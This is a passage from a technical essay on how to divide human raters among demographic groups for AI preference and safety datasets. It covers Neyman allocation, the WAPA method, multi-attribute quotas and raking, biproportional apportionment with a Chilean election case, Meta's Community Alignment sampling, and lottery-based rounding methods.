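A developer may want to compare groups as well as estimate the population average. The variance of the difference between two groups' averages is $S_g^2/n_g + S_h^2/n_h$, where $S$ is the standard deviation of a group's ratings and $n$ is its number of raters. This variance doesn't depend on population shares, so a small group needs as many raters as a large one with the same standard deviation. If the standard deviations differ, dividing a fixed total of raters in proportion to them gives the most precise comparison.

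The table compares four ways to divide 60 raters among groups A, B and C. It assumes ratings on a 100-point scale, with a spread of 10 points in A and B and 20 in C. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and is roughly the typical error from drawing raters at random.

| Division | A, B and C | Standard error, population average | Standard error, gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
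| Proportional | 27, 27, 6 | 1.47 | 8.4 |
| Wright's optimum | 25, 24, 11 | 1.42 | 6.4 |
| Equal | 20, 20, 20 | 1.49 | 5.0 |
| In proportion to spread | 15, 15, 30 | 1.68 | 4.5 |

The first three divisions are almost equally good for the population average, but the proportional one is much worse for the comparison. A developer who wants both estimates could use equal numbers here and lose very little precision, because there are few groups and their sizes differ only moderately. With one group of 70% and 30 groups of 1%, all with the same spread, equal numbers would make the variance of the population average about 15 times as large as proportional numbers would.

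Survey organizations often accept this drawback to some extent. *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, Yansaneh's chapter in a United Nations handbook, describes sampling regions at different rates so that each regional estimate is precise enough. Some AI safety datasets come closer to equal group sizes. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents 31,980 ratings of 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and an AI-generated image, with about the same number of ratings from each of 30 demographic groups. Each group rated 936 of the pairs on average. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) analyzes image ratings from nearly equal numbers of raters in each combination of two genders, five ethnicities and three generations.

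Recruiting equal numbers of raters from each group lets researchers see where groups disagree about what is harmful. But a model trained on the pooled ratings would learn from a population unlike any country's, in which every combination of gender, ethnicity and generation is equally common.

### Estimating the spreads

To use Neyman allocation, the developer must estimate each group's spread before collecting the ratings. A bad estimate can make the result worse than ignoring the groups and sampling at random, according to the university lecture *Stratified Sampling* (2025). In the running example, suppose the developer assumes that C's spread is double the others'. Compared with proportional allocation, the variance is about 7% lower if the assumption is right and 4.5% higher if C's spread is the same as the others'.

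A panel also rates many prompts, and the group whose members disagree most about one prompt may agree about the next. No single way of dividing raters among the groups is therefore best for every prompt. The lecture recommends a compromise when a survey has several important outcomes.

Costs can also differ between groups. If a rater from group $g$ costs $c_g$, the best number of raters from that group is proportional to $W_gS_g/\sqrt{c_g}$, so a group whose members cost four times as much to recruit gets half as many raters relative to the others. This is efficient, but it reduces the evidence about groups that are hard to reach.

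Researchers have started using AI predictions to estimate spreads, mostly to choose which items people should label rather than which people to ask. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) treats an automatic score $s$ as the probability of a positive human label and uses $s(1-s)$ as the variance. On the preference dataset HelpSteer3, the paper reports errors 3.0% and 7.1% below the baseline with two models. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead revises its estimates of the spreads as labels arrive.

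If AI predictions fill in for missing human answers, collecting more human answers would add little on questions the model predicts well, even if people disagree widely about them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) keeps Neyman's square-root form but replaces the variance of human answers with the variance left after correcting the model's predictions with human data.

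### Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to preference data and adds explicit priorities among people. Its method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), divides a budget of labels among individuals, each described by a written profile called a persona. Each persona compares $M$ pairs of responses. A base model predicts the probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that persona $i$ prefers the first response in comparison $j$. The developer can collect the true answer, $Y_{ij}$, for $B$ comparisons and uses the predictions for the rest.

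For a set $S$ of purchased labels, the persona's utility measures how accurately the training data represent that person:

$$U_i(S) = 1 - \frac{e_{i1}+e_{i2}+\dots+e_{iM}}{M}.$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the expected squared difference between the prediction and the true answer, or zero if the developer has bought that answer. Each purchase therefore raises its persona's utility or leaves it unchanged. The method chooses $S$ to maximize total welfare,

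$$J(S) = \sum_i w_i\,h_\rho(U_i(S)+\varepsilon), \qquad h_\rho(u)=\frac{u^\rho}{\rho},$$

with $h_0(u)=\log u$ and $\varepsilon$ a small positive constant, set to 0.5 in the main experiments.

The parameter $\gamma$ sets the weight of each member of a chosen target group relative to everyone else, and $\rho$ sets the priority for people whom the data represent badly. At $\rho=1$ an improvement counts the same for everyone, while at lower values it counts more for people with low utility. Ding and colleagues prove that when one division is uniquely best for the worst-off persona, a sufficiently negative $\rho$ selects it whatever the weights are. They also prove that maximizing average utility can leave a group below a minimum standard that the budget could have met, and that some set of group weights would meet that standard.

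The developer does not know the true answers before buying them, so WAPA estimates each label's value from other models. If $\hat\mu_{ij}$ is the average prediction of these reference models, the expected error that the label would remove is

$$s_{ij} = (\hat p_{ij}-\hat\mu_{ij})^2 + \hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat\mu_{ij}).$$

The first term is large when the base model disagrees with the reference models. The second is the variance of a yes-or-no answer, as in Neyman allocation. The welfare gain from the label is then approximately

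$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\,\left(\hat U_i+\varepsilon\right)^{\rho-1},$$

where $\hat U_i$ is the persona's estimated utility so far. WAPA buys the label with the largest exact gain, updates that persona's utility and repeats.

The proof of optimality closely resembles Wright's. The method selects each persona's most valuable labels first, and as a persona's utility rises, an equal improvement adds no more to welfare than before. The gains from successive labels for a persona therefore never increase, and the procedure picks the $B$ largest gains across all personas. The guarantee applies to estimated welfare, so its value depends on how accurate the reference models' predictions are.

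### What the experiments found

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on two data sources. Roleplay has six collections of invented personas with model-generated preferences. The African collection, for example, has 77 personas with 612 comparisons each. OpinionQA has real survey answers, and the study used answers from 3,130 Americans in four regions, who each answered 30 multiple-choice questions. The researchers hid the existing answers and revealed the ones that each method chose, so they did not recruit anyone to supply labels. The base model was a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and three larger models served as references.

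With a budget of 20% of comparisons and no special priorities, WAPA raised average utility in the African collection from 81.9% to 90.4%, compared with 85.5% for random selection. It also had the highest average utility in every other collection and region. Its lead was less consistent for the target group, a random 10% of personas. With priorities set to $\gamma=2$ and $\rho=-5$, a simpler method that collects labels where the reference models disagree outperformed WAPA for the target group in the American South.

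A group's share of the labels did not rise in proportion to its weight. At $\rho=1$, doubling the target group's weight gave the group, about a tenth of the personas, more than a third of the labels and raised its utility by 9 to 10 percentage points. Doubling the weight doubles the value of every label the group could receive, so many of those labels rise above the cutoff at once.

The parameter $\rho$ had a much weaker effect because the personas' utilities were close together. Without extra weight for the target group, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points. In the African collection, the worst-represented tenth began at 77% and the average was 82%, so even $\rho=-5$ gave that tenth only about 25% more priority.

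The researchers then trained the base model with DPO on four Roleplay collections. They compared the results with two reference models, one trained only on AI predictions and the other only on the dataset's true labels. With $\gamma=2$, $\rho=-5$ and true labels for 20% of comparisons, WAPA recovered 75–86% of the gap in average utility between the reference models, including in tests on personas absent from training. The best competing method recovered 50–59%.

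For personas seen in training, full labeling improved average utility by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, and buying 20% of the labels at random recovered about two-fifths of that. A model generated Roleplay's preferences, so the result is untested on people's own preferences. Thirteen human raters did rank the trained models' answers by how well they suited a persona, and WAPA's average rank was about the same as full labeling's, but these raters were judging on behalf of invented people.

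Changing the priorities had little effect after training. In the two collections where the researchers tried four settings, each measure of utility for seen personas, including the target group's, varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing informative labels mattered more than choosing which group to favor, since WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37 points.

### Growing the label budget

WAPA avoids the Alabama paradox for the same reason that divisor methods do. The detailed algorithm breaks ties in a fixed order and produces one ordered list of labels to collect, and a budget of $B$ covers the first $B$ entries. Raising the budget to $B+1$ adds one label and keeps the rest, so no persona or group can lose a label.

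Adding a persona cannot move labels between existing personas either, as long as $\gamma$, $\rho$ and the existing members of the target group stay the same. It changes every existing weight by the same factor, so the existing personas receive labels in the same order as before. They may get fewer labels in total, but none gains while another loses. The quota rule has no direct counterpart, because WAPA never assigns a persona a target number of labels.

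These results hold only if the predictions stay fixed. If a company retrains its base model after the first batch, the estimated value of every remaining label changes. Recalculating for the larger budget might then assign a persona fewer labels than it already has. The company can avoid this by keeping the labels it has bought, setting their errors to zero and using the new predictions only to choose the next purchases.

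## Recruitment quotas on several attributes at once

The methods described so far put each rater in exactly one group. A developer who wants a panel to match the population on gender, age and ethnicity at once usually sets recruitment quotas, which are a minimum and maximum number of raters from each category. If the two are equal, the quota is an exact number.

### Separate and combined quotas

Suppose half of a population are women, half are under 45, and each of the four combinations makes up a quarter. A developer recruiting 40 raters could set separate quotas of 20 women, 20 men, 20 people under 45 and 20 people aged 45 or over. A panel of 20 young women and 20 older men meets all four quotas, although it contains no young men or older women. The separate quotas allow any panel with $x$ young women, $20-x$ young men, $20-x$ older women and $x$ older men, which makes 21 possible mixes.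 Combined quotas of 10 people from each combination would allow only one mix.

Whether this matters depends on how opinions vary. If age and gender each change a person's chance of preferring a response by a fixed amount, and the amounts add up, all 21 mixes give the same average. But suppose 60% of young women, older women and older men prefer response X, and only 20% of young men do. The population average is 50%, but a panel of young women and older men gives 60%, and a panel of young men and older women gives 40%. Researchers using the first panel also cannot tell whether a disagreement between its two halves comes from age or gender.

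Combined quotas prevent this, but they need many more categories. Two genders, four age bands and six ethnic categories require 12 separate quotas or 48 combined ones. A developer can compromise by combining only the attributes most likely to interact, for example treating age and gender as one attribute with eight categories.

The Sortition Foundation's *Core Concepts*, a guide to open-source software for selecting citizens' assemblies, describes another compromise, an option called Diversimax. It keeps the separate quotas and looks for the panel with the most varied combinations of attributes. It returns one best panel, so the selection is no longer a lottery.

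### Raking

If a panel could hold fractions of a person, a developer could meet separate targets by raking. This means multiplying each row of a table by a factor, then each column, and repeating until all the totals are right. Take an invented pool of 100 people:

| | Under 45 | 45 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Men | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Each row and column should total 50. Multiplying the women's row by 50/52 and the men's by 50/48 corrects the rows, but the columns then total 59.6 and 40.4. Scaling the columns to 50 changes the row totals to 48.1 and 51.9. Scaling the rows again brings the columns within 0.4 of their targets, and with further rounds the table converges to 30 young women, 20 older women, 20 young men and 30 older men.

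Each final entry is the original entry $v_{ij}$ multiplied by one factor for its row and one for its column:

$$x_{ij} = r_i\,c_j\,v_{ij}.$$

These factors cancel out of the ratio $v_{11}v_{22}/(v_{12}v_{21})$, which measures how strongly the two attributes go together. The ratio is $(36 \times 24)/(16 \times 24) = 864/384 = 2.25$ in the pool and $900/400 = 2.25$ after raking. Raking therefore corrects the totals but keeps the pool's association between age and gender. If each combination makes up a quarter of the population, the raked table still has too many young women and older men. To correct that, the developer needs population figures for the combinations.

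Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Proportionality in Multiple Dimensions to Design Electoral Systems*, give a principled argument for scaling tables this way, with any number of attributes. They prove that it is the only rule for dividing fractional places that has three properties:

- If a single common factor makes every total right, the rule uses that factor.
- If someone takes part of the table and divides again the places that part received, the result stays the same.
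- If two categories of an attribute have identical entries and identical targets, they receive identical places.

The second and third properties together imply that multiplying a whole category by a constant does not change the result. One can therefore rescale the categories until every total matches its target, and the first property then determines the answer. The theorem applies to whatever starting table is given, so it does not justify starting from an unrepresentative pool.

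### Whole numbers on two attributes

In 1989 Michel Balinski and Gabrielle Demange extended divisor methods to tables with two attributes. Their method, biproportional apportionment, multiplies each row and column by a factor, as raking does. It then rounds every entry and adjusts the factors until the rounded entries add up to the required row and column totals.

The running example's panel of 20 has 9 places for group A, 9 for B and 2 for C. Suppose the developer also wants 10 women and 10 men, and the population figures give these entitlements:

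| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Men | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |

Rounding each entry to the nearest whole number gives the groups the right totals but produces 9 women and 11 men. Multiplying the women's row by 1.1 and the columns for A and B by 0.95 changes the women's entries to 5.43, 4.60 and 0.44, and the men's to 3.61, 4.37 and 1.60. Rounding now gives 5, 5 and 0 women and 4, 4 and 2 men, so every total is right. Both of C's raters are men, although women make up a fifth of C's entitlement.

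With two attributes, suitable factors exist whenever the totals are achievable. Each place links one gender to one group, so filling the panel is like sending whole units through a network from genders to groups. If the limits in such a network are whole numbers and a fractional solution exists, so does a whole-number one.

This guarantee applies to one panel at a time. As with the quota rule, a panel that meets its recruitment quotas can be impossible to enlarge without removing someone. Suppose a pool has plenty of young women, young men and older men, but only one older woman. The first panel has two places, with quotas of one woman, one man, one younger person and one older person. The developer picks a young man and the older woman. The budget then grows to three places, and the quotas become two women, one man, one younger person and two older people. The only panel that fits is a young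 woman, the older woman and an older man, so the young man has to leave.

No category's quota fell, so the Alabama paradox did not occur for any category, but a rater still lost a place because the panel grew. The developer could have avoided this by starting with a young woman and an older man, then adding the older woman. Using a house-monotone method for each attribute separately is therefore not enough to protect raters already on the panel.

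### What breaks at three attributes

With three attributes, exact quotas can be impossible to meet with whole numbers of people even when fractional numbers would meet them. Suppose three digits, each 0 or 1, describe each person's attributes, such as gender, age and whether they have a degree. The pool has many people of each of the types 000, 011, 101 and 110, and no others. The developer wants half of the panel on each side of every attribute.

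Giving each type a quarter of the weight satisfies everything, because each digit is 1 in exactly two of the four types. For a panel of $n$ people, let $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the numbers of types 011, 101 and 110. The quotas require

$$c+d = \frac n2, \qquad b+d = \frac n2, \qquad b+c = \frac n2.$$

The only solution is $b=c=d=n/4$, which leaves another $n/4$ for type 000. A panel therefore exists only if $n$ is divisible by four. With four raters, the developer takes one of each type. With six, the quotas are three on each side, and no panel meets them all, even though the pool has many people of every type. With eight, the quotas can be met again.

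As in the Alabama paradox, enlarging the panel causes the problem, but here the result is that no panel can meet the quotas, instead of one group losing a place. Slightly relaxing the quotas solves this. For example, a panel of six with one person each of types 000 and 011 and two each of types 101 and 110 splits 4 to 2 on the first attribute and evenly on the other two.

A panel can meet quotas on every pair of attributes and still lack some combinations of all three. In the panel of four, each of the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 appears once for any two digits, so every pair of attributes is perfectly balanced, yet half of the eight possible types are absent.

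### How far the totals may have to move

In 2022, Javier Cembrano, José Correa and Victor Verdugo proved a limit on how much a developer needs to relax the targets. Let $\alpha_i$ be the largest number of places by which any category of attribute $i$ may miss its target. If the targets are achievable with fractions, a proportional whole-number table within these deviations exists whenever

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\alpha_i+2} \le 1.$$

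With two attributes, all targets can be met exactly, which agrees with Balinski and Demange. With three, allowing a deviation of one place on each attribute is enough, since $3 \times 1/3 = 1$. A developer who cares most about one of the three can instead meet its targets exactly and allow deviations of one and four places on the other two. With seven attributes, a deviation of five places on each is enough.

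The condition comes from a counting argument. The proof starts with a table that meets every target using fractions, chosen so that rounding any entry up or down keeps the result proportional. Suppose $F$ entries are still fractional. The procedure keeps a category's total fixed only while the category contains at least $\alpha_i+2$ fractional entries. Every fractional entry belongs to one category of each attribute, so attribute $i$ has at most $F/(\alpha_i+2)$ fixed totals. Under the condition, there are at most $F$ fixed totals across all attributes. If there are exactly $F$, one is redundant, because each attribute's totals have the same sum.

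The fractional entries can therefore still change without disturbing the fixed totals. The procedure adjusts them until at least one becomes whole, then repeats. When it stops holding a category's total fixed, at most $\alpha_i+1$ of the category's entries are fractional, so the total can change by less than $\alpha_i+1$ from then on. Both the target and the final total are whole numbers, so they differ by at most $\alpha_i$.

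Five places can be a lot for a small group. On a panel of 145, the size that Sana and colleagues used with seven attributes, five places are 3.4 percentage points. A group with 2% of the population is entitled to 2.9 places, so it could get none and the guarantee would still hold. A developer can set a minimum for particular combinations of attributes, because Cembrano and colleagues extended the theorem to tables with lower and upper limits on each entry. The upper limits can also reflect how many people of each type are in the pool. The theorem still requires that some fractional table satisfy all the limits.

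The 2022 theorem does not directly control the size of the whole panel, which could end up with a few people too many or too few. Cembrano, Moraga and Verdugo (2025), in *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets*, added a bound on that error. If $s$ is the sum on the left of the condition and is less than 1, the panel's size is off by at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{1-s} - 2 \right\rceil$$

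places, where the brackets mean rounding up. Allowing deviations of two on each of three attributes gives $s = 3/4$, so the total is off by at most two. For seven attributes, deviations of six give $s = 7/8$ and a total within six.

If one attribute meets its targets exactly, the panel's size is also exact, because that attribute's categories add up to the whole panel. The other attributes must then be allowed larger deviations from their targets. With seven attributes, meeting one exactly means allowing deviations of up to ten on each of the other six. This is a worst-case figure, and an actual panel may need much less.

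### A test on Chile's constitutional convention

Chile's 2021 election for a constitutional convention provided a realistic test. The convention had 155 seats, 17 of them reserved for ethnic groups. Cembrano and colleagues divided the other 138 by district, political list and gender. There were 28 districts with three to eight seats each, and the law required gender balance.

The official method treated each district separately, dividing its seats among the lists by Jefferson's method. If one gender was then over-represented, the elected candidate of that gender who had the fewest votes was replaced by the best-placed unelected candidate of the other gender from the same sublist.

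The proposed alternative sets national totals for lists and genders along with the legal total for each district. It multiplies the votes in each combination of district, list and gender by three factors, then rounds down. Of the four versions tested, the basic one and one that guaranteed a seat to each district's top candidate met every total exactly. The other two, which excluded lists with less than 3% of the vote, missed the gender target by one seat.

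They also ran simulations with 1,200 random sets of votes from four distributions. Most needed no deviation. The rest deviated only on gender, usually by one seat and very rarely by two or three. The theory had allowed for deviations of up to four seats on gender plus one in each district.

These results suggest that the worst cases are uncommon, but a pool of raters could be harder to balance than an election. Chile's election had more than 1,300 candidates, and major lists ran both men and women across the country. A pool that lacks some combinations of attributes, like the one with four types, gives a method fewer ways to adjust its selection.

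Rounding separately in every country or region can exclude a group that would earn places on its overall total. In the election, one list won almost 4% of the national vote but got no seats from the official method, because it fell short in each district. It got five seats under the methods that used national totals. Group C had the same problem when a company recruited in batches of four and rounded each batch separately.

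Using national totals, however, made the results less proportional within districts. The basic version reduced the national error from 4.6% to 1.8% on the Gallagher index, which measures the distance between actual and proportional seat shares, but increased the average district error from 14.5% to 18.5%. Similarly, a developer who balances a multi-country dataset as a whole may leave individual countries unbalanced, which matters if someone later trains a separate model on each country's ratings.

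### Percentage tolerances

Developers often write quotas as percentages with a tolerance. Because the number of raters must be whole, even a quota on a single attribute can be impossible to meet. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population and its number of raters must be within 10% of its entitlement. On a panel of 150, the entitlement is 3 and the allowed range is 2.7 to 3.3, so three raters meet the quota. On a panel of 170, the entitlement is 3.4 and the allowed range is 3.06 to 3.74, which contains no whole number, so the quota can't be met.

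For this group, a strict band rules out panel sizes below 46, from 56 to 90, from 112 to 136, from 167 to 181 and from 223 to 227. Every size from 228 up works. More generally, a tolerance of $\pm t$ around an entitlement of $q$ gives a band of width $2tq$, which always contains a whole number once $q$ reaches $1/(2t)$, or five places for a tolerance of 10%.

The developer can avoid the gaps by rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. On the panel of 170, the quota becomes 3 to 4. The range always includes the entitlement rounded down and rounded up, so it never conflicts with the quota rule. But rounding this way also loosens the tolerance. On the panel of 150, it changes 2.7 to 3.3 into 2 to 4, and each limit is a third away from the entitlement.

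For a small group, a tolerance in percentage points behaves differently from a relative one. A tolerance of five points around 2% allows anything up to 7%, so a panel of 150 could have between 0 and 10 members of the group. Because this range includes zero, it always contains a whole number, but it doesn't guarantee the group a rater. For a group with half of the population, a tolerance of five percentage points is the same as a relative tolerance of 10%.

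The input file for the Sortition Foundation's software lists a whole-number minimum and maximum for each category, such as 45 to 55 men on a panel of 100, so whoever prepares the file, not the software, rounds the percentages. Two organizers who start from the same percentages can therefore give the software different quotas without noticing. Publishing the whole-number limits as well as the percentages would show how each organizer rounded.

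The software checks whether the quotas can all be met together. A simple check is whether each attribute's minimums add up to no more than the panel size and its maximums to no less. The quotas for the panel of six from the four-type pool pass this check, but no panel can meet them. The Sortition Foundation's *Committee Selection Algorithms* (2026) describes a fuller test, in which a solver searches for a panel of the right size that meets every quota. If none exists, a second calculation finds the smallest changes to the quotas that would allow one.

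That calculation penalizes cuts to small minimums more heavily than cuts to large ones. Raising a maximum by one place carries a penalty of 1, while lowering a minimum of $m$ by one place carries a penalty of $1+2/m$. The penalty is therefore 3 for reducing a minimum from 1 to 0, but only 1.2 for reducing one from 10 to 9. This makes the software less likely to propose removing a category's only guaranteed rater than taking one from a large category, though it can still do so.

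The Sortition Foundation's *Advanced Usage* also suggests recruiting more people in scarce categories or trying a smaller or larger panel. Changing the panel size brings back the risk that organizers will choose a size for its effect on a particular group, as in the Colorado case.

### How Community Alignment balanced its samples

Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta, shows the effect of tolerances in practice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe collecting 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using candidate responses deliberately made more varied than usual. They asked a recruitment company to recruit participants who matched each country's generative AI users by age, gender, education and ethnicity, but they used national figures for ethnicity because they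 had no such data on users.

The company could invite suitable people, but many did not complete the work. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment for underrepresented groups, but the final Indian sample was still 69% male.

They then used an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies to select a subset in each country, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The subsets contain 2,215 people altogether. Every category is within 5 percentage points of its target, except people aged 55 or over in France and Italy, who are within 10.

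The gender target was an even split. For each subset, the table gives the number of women, calculated from the published percentages, and the lowest number that a 5-point tolerance allows before rounding.

| Country | All raters | Balanced subset | Women in subset | 45% of subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 672 | 350 | 158 | 157.5 |
| France | 505 | 225 | 102 | 101.25 |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 131 | 130.5 |
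| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 259 | 258.75 |
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 349 | 348.75 |

In all five countries, the number of women is the smallest whole number that reaches 45%. The limit was therefore strict, since outward rounding would have allowed one fewer woman in each subset. The numbers probably follow this pattern because the algorithm keeps people's chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. Women were less than 45% of the raters in every country, so raising their share above the minimum would have made those chances less equal.

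The 5-point tolerance lowered women's share by almost the full 5 points in every subset. Because the errors all go in the same direction, they don't cancel when the subsets are combined, and women make up 999 of the 2,215 people, or 45.1%. A narrower band for gender would have helped. The American shortfall did not come from a lack of women alone, since the overall American sample contained nearly 300.

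The pool had too few older people. The percentages imply that France had 39 raters aged 55 or over and Italy had 47, and that the subsets include all of them. The researchers could therefore raise this group's share only by making the subsets smaller. Instead, they relaxed the tolerance to 10 points.

The smallest categories had little protection. The full American sample included 18 people in the ethnic category "Other", and the balanced subset included 3. An even split between women and men also leaves no target share for anyone else. The full samples had 12 people whose gender was recorded as "Other", and the subsets kept only the 4 in Brazil.

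The ethnic categories are not comparable across countries. France and Italy lack suitable census data, so the researchers used immigration status in France and nationality in Italy. For India, they distinguished Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other groups. A subset can meet its ethnic targets under these definitions and still fail to reflect differences within a category, such as those between immigrants from different regions.

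Zhang and colleagues also hoped to balance education, but found it the hardest attribute to match and left it out of the quotas. All raters needed some English to follow the instructions, which probably made it harder to recruit people with less schooling outside the United States. In the French subset, 48% had at least some graduate education and only 8% had no more than secondary education. For this reason, the researchers warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

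The published breakdown lists each attribute separately, so it does not show how age and gender combine. If the women in a subset are mostly young and the men mostly older, its age and gender figures would look the same as if the two attributes were unrelated. Users of the dataset can check this before training by counting the raters in each combination, and can adjust the weights if every important combination has enough raters.

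## Choosing raters by lottery

Community Alignment's balancing algorithm comes from citizens' assemblies, which choose their members partly by lottery. A developer can use lotteries to decide which groups get the leftover places after rounding and which people fill a panel.

### Rounding by chance

In the running example with a panel of 294, the largest-remainder method always gives the one leftover place to group C. A lottery can instead give it to C with probability 0.4 and to A and B with probability 0.3 each, matching the groups' leftover fractions. Every possible result satisfies the quota rule, and C gets 29.4 places on average, which is its entitlement.

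Lotteries help most when groups are entitled to less than one place. Suppose one group has 70% of the population, 15 groups have 1.1% each and another 15 have 0.9% each. On a panel of 40, the large group gets 28 places, leaving 12 for the small groups. The largest-remainder method gives all 12 to groups with 1.1%, so the groups with 0.9%, which together make up 13.5% of the population, never get a rater, however often the developer repeats the exercise. Under a lottery, each of them gets a rater 36% of the time.

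Lotteries also make small errors in population figures matter less. New York was entitled to 26.56 House seats after the 2020 census and received 26. As Gölz and colleagues point out, 89 more residents would have given it a 27th. In a lottery, those residents would have raised the state's expected number of seats by only 0.0001.

A single panel still has either 29 or 30 raters from C, so exact averages matter more to a developer that recruits repeatedly. A developer that guarantees every group a rater can't achieve exact averages, because a group entitled to 0.4 of a place always gets a whole one.

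### Grimmett's procedure

When several places are left over, the developer cannot simply draw for each group separately, because the number of winners would vary. The mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed a solution in 2004:

1. Put the groups in random order.
2. Round every entitlement down and hand out those places.
3. Lay the leftover fractions end to end on a number line, starting from a random point $U$ between 0 and 1.
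4. Give one more place to each group whose stretch of the line contains a whole number.

On a panel of 295, the leftover fractions are 0.75 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.5 for C, and two places remain. Suppose the order is A, B, C and $U$ is 0.6. A's stretch runs from 0.6 to 1.35, B's from 1.35 to 2.1 and C's from 2.1 to 2.6. The whole numbers 1 and 2 fall in A's and B's stretches, so A and B get the places. C misses out whenever $U$ is above 0.5, which happens half the time.

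A stretch of length 0.5 with a random starting point contains a whole number with probability 0.5, wherever it lies in the order. The same holds for any other fraction, so each group's chance of an extra place equals its leftover fraction. The lengths of the stretches add up to the number of places left, so the line always contains exactly that many whole numbers.

### How the Alabama paradox returns

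Suppose the company draws once for 294 places and again for 295. C gets a 30th place in the first draw with probability 0.4 and misses it in the second with probability 0.5. So C loses a place with probability $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, even though the panel has grown. A and B each lose one with probability $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$.

The largest-remainder method is worse at this step because it always takes a place from C. Over all panel sizes, though, fresh lotteries cause more losses. Under fresh lotteries, C loses a place in 12% of one-place increases on average, compared with 10% under the largest-remainder method. A and B each lose a place in almost 3% of increases, but never lose one under the largest-remainder method.

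Keeping the same order and the same $U$ does not solve the problem. Suppose four groups have sizes 1, 2, 1 and 2, in that order, and the panel has two places. If $U$ is above two-thirds, Grimmett's procedure gives both places to the smaller groups. As described earlier, extending this panel to three places requires breaking the quota rule or dismissing someone.

A lottery can avoid all such dead ends and still give a group too few places on average, as another example from Gölz and colleagues shows. Four groups have 45%, 25%, 15% and 15% of the population. On a panel of three, the second group is entitled to 0.75 of a place, so it must get no place in a quarter of draws. Suppose the other groups get one place each in those draws. On a panel of four, the second group is entitled to exactly one place, so the fourth place must go to it and the largest group stays at one. In the remaining draws,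 the quota rule allows the largest group at most two. Its average is then at most $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 2 = 1.75$, but it is entitled to 1.8. The probabilities for the smaller panel therefore have to be chosen with the larger one in mind.

### Cumulative rounding

Gölz and colleagues solve this with a single lottery that decides which group gets each place, in order. Their method, cumulative rounding, can be pictured as a table with a row for each place and a column for each group. Each entry is the chance that the place goes to that group, so every row in the running example is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

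The method turns these entries into zeros and ones through a series of random steps. Each step picks a chain of undecided entries and alternately raises and lowers them, using a weighted coin to choose the direction so that every entry's expected value stays the same. If one group's chance of a place rises, another's falls, and exactly one group ends up with it. Extra links between the rows make a group that has just gained a place less likely to gain the next few, and keep every group's running total at its entitlement rounded up or down, for every panel size.

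In the running example, C must get exactly one of the first ten places, one of the next ten, and so on, with each place in a block equally likely. Its 30th place is therefore somewhere from the 291st to the 300th. The chance that C has received it is 0.4 on a panel of 294 and 0.5 on a panel of 295, as C's entitlement requires, and once C receives the place, it keeps it as the panel grows.

Cumulative rounding also suits data collected in batches. If a company recruits four raters at a time and draws separately for each batch, C gets 5.6 places on average over 14 batches, but has about a one-in-eight chance of getting three or fewer. Cumulative rounding always gives it five or six. Gölz and colleagues apply the same idea to a proposal for a smaller European Commission, in which a lottery every five years would choose 15 of the 27 member states to send a commissioner. In a simulation of separate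 lotteries, it took 150 years to reach a 99% chance that every state had sent one. Cumulative rounding would guarantee each state a turn within 55 years.

The population paradox remains, because each outcome of the lottery is a fixed rule, and no fixed rule can both avoid that paradox and always satisfy the quota rule. Gölz and colleagues describe a lottery that avoids the paradox by giving up the quota rule. For a single panel, it amounts to drawing a group for each place independently, in proportion to population. On a panel of 40, C would have a 1.5% chance of getting no raters.

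### Groups that win together

With three groups, exact averages determine the entire lottery, because at most two places are left over and the developer is choosing either the one group that gets an extra place or the one that doesn't. With four or more groups, lotteries with identical averages can differ in which groups tend to get extra places together. This matters if a panel votes and several groups could form a majority.

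*Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (Correa, Gölz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an 11-seat parliament and six parties, three on the left and three on the right. The left has 35% of the vote and needs an extra seat for each of its parties to win a majority. Grimmett's procedure never gives it all three extra seats, whatever the order of the parties. Then 60 of the 1,100 voters switch from left to right, leaving every left-wing party with a leftover fraction of 0.1 and every right-wing party with 0.9. If left and right alternate on the number line, all three left-wing stretches now contain a whole number at once with probability 0.1, so losing votes has given the left a chance of winning a majority.

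A sampling method that the statistician Sampford published in 1967 avoids this. Let $f_i$ be group $i$'s leftover fraction and $r$ the number of leftover places:

1. Draw one group, giving group $i$ the probability $f_i/r$.
2. Draw $r-1$ more groups, returning each to the draw afterward, with probabilities proportional to $f_i/(1-f_i)$.
3. If all $r$ groups are different, give each a place. Otherwise, start again.

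For example, three groups might have leftover fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with two places to fill. The first draw picks them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the second with probabilities in the ratio 9 to 9 to 0.25. About 55% of attempts produce two different groups. In those, the first two groups are picked together 80% of the time and each of the other pairs 10% of the time, so each group's chance of getting a place equals its leftover fraction.

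The special first draw makes the averages exact. If we instead drew for each group separately, using its own fraction, and started again until exactly two groups won, the third group in this example would get a place only 5% of the time, not 20%.

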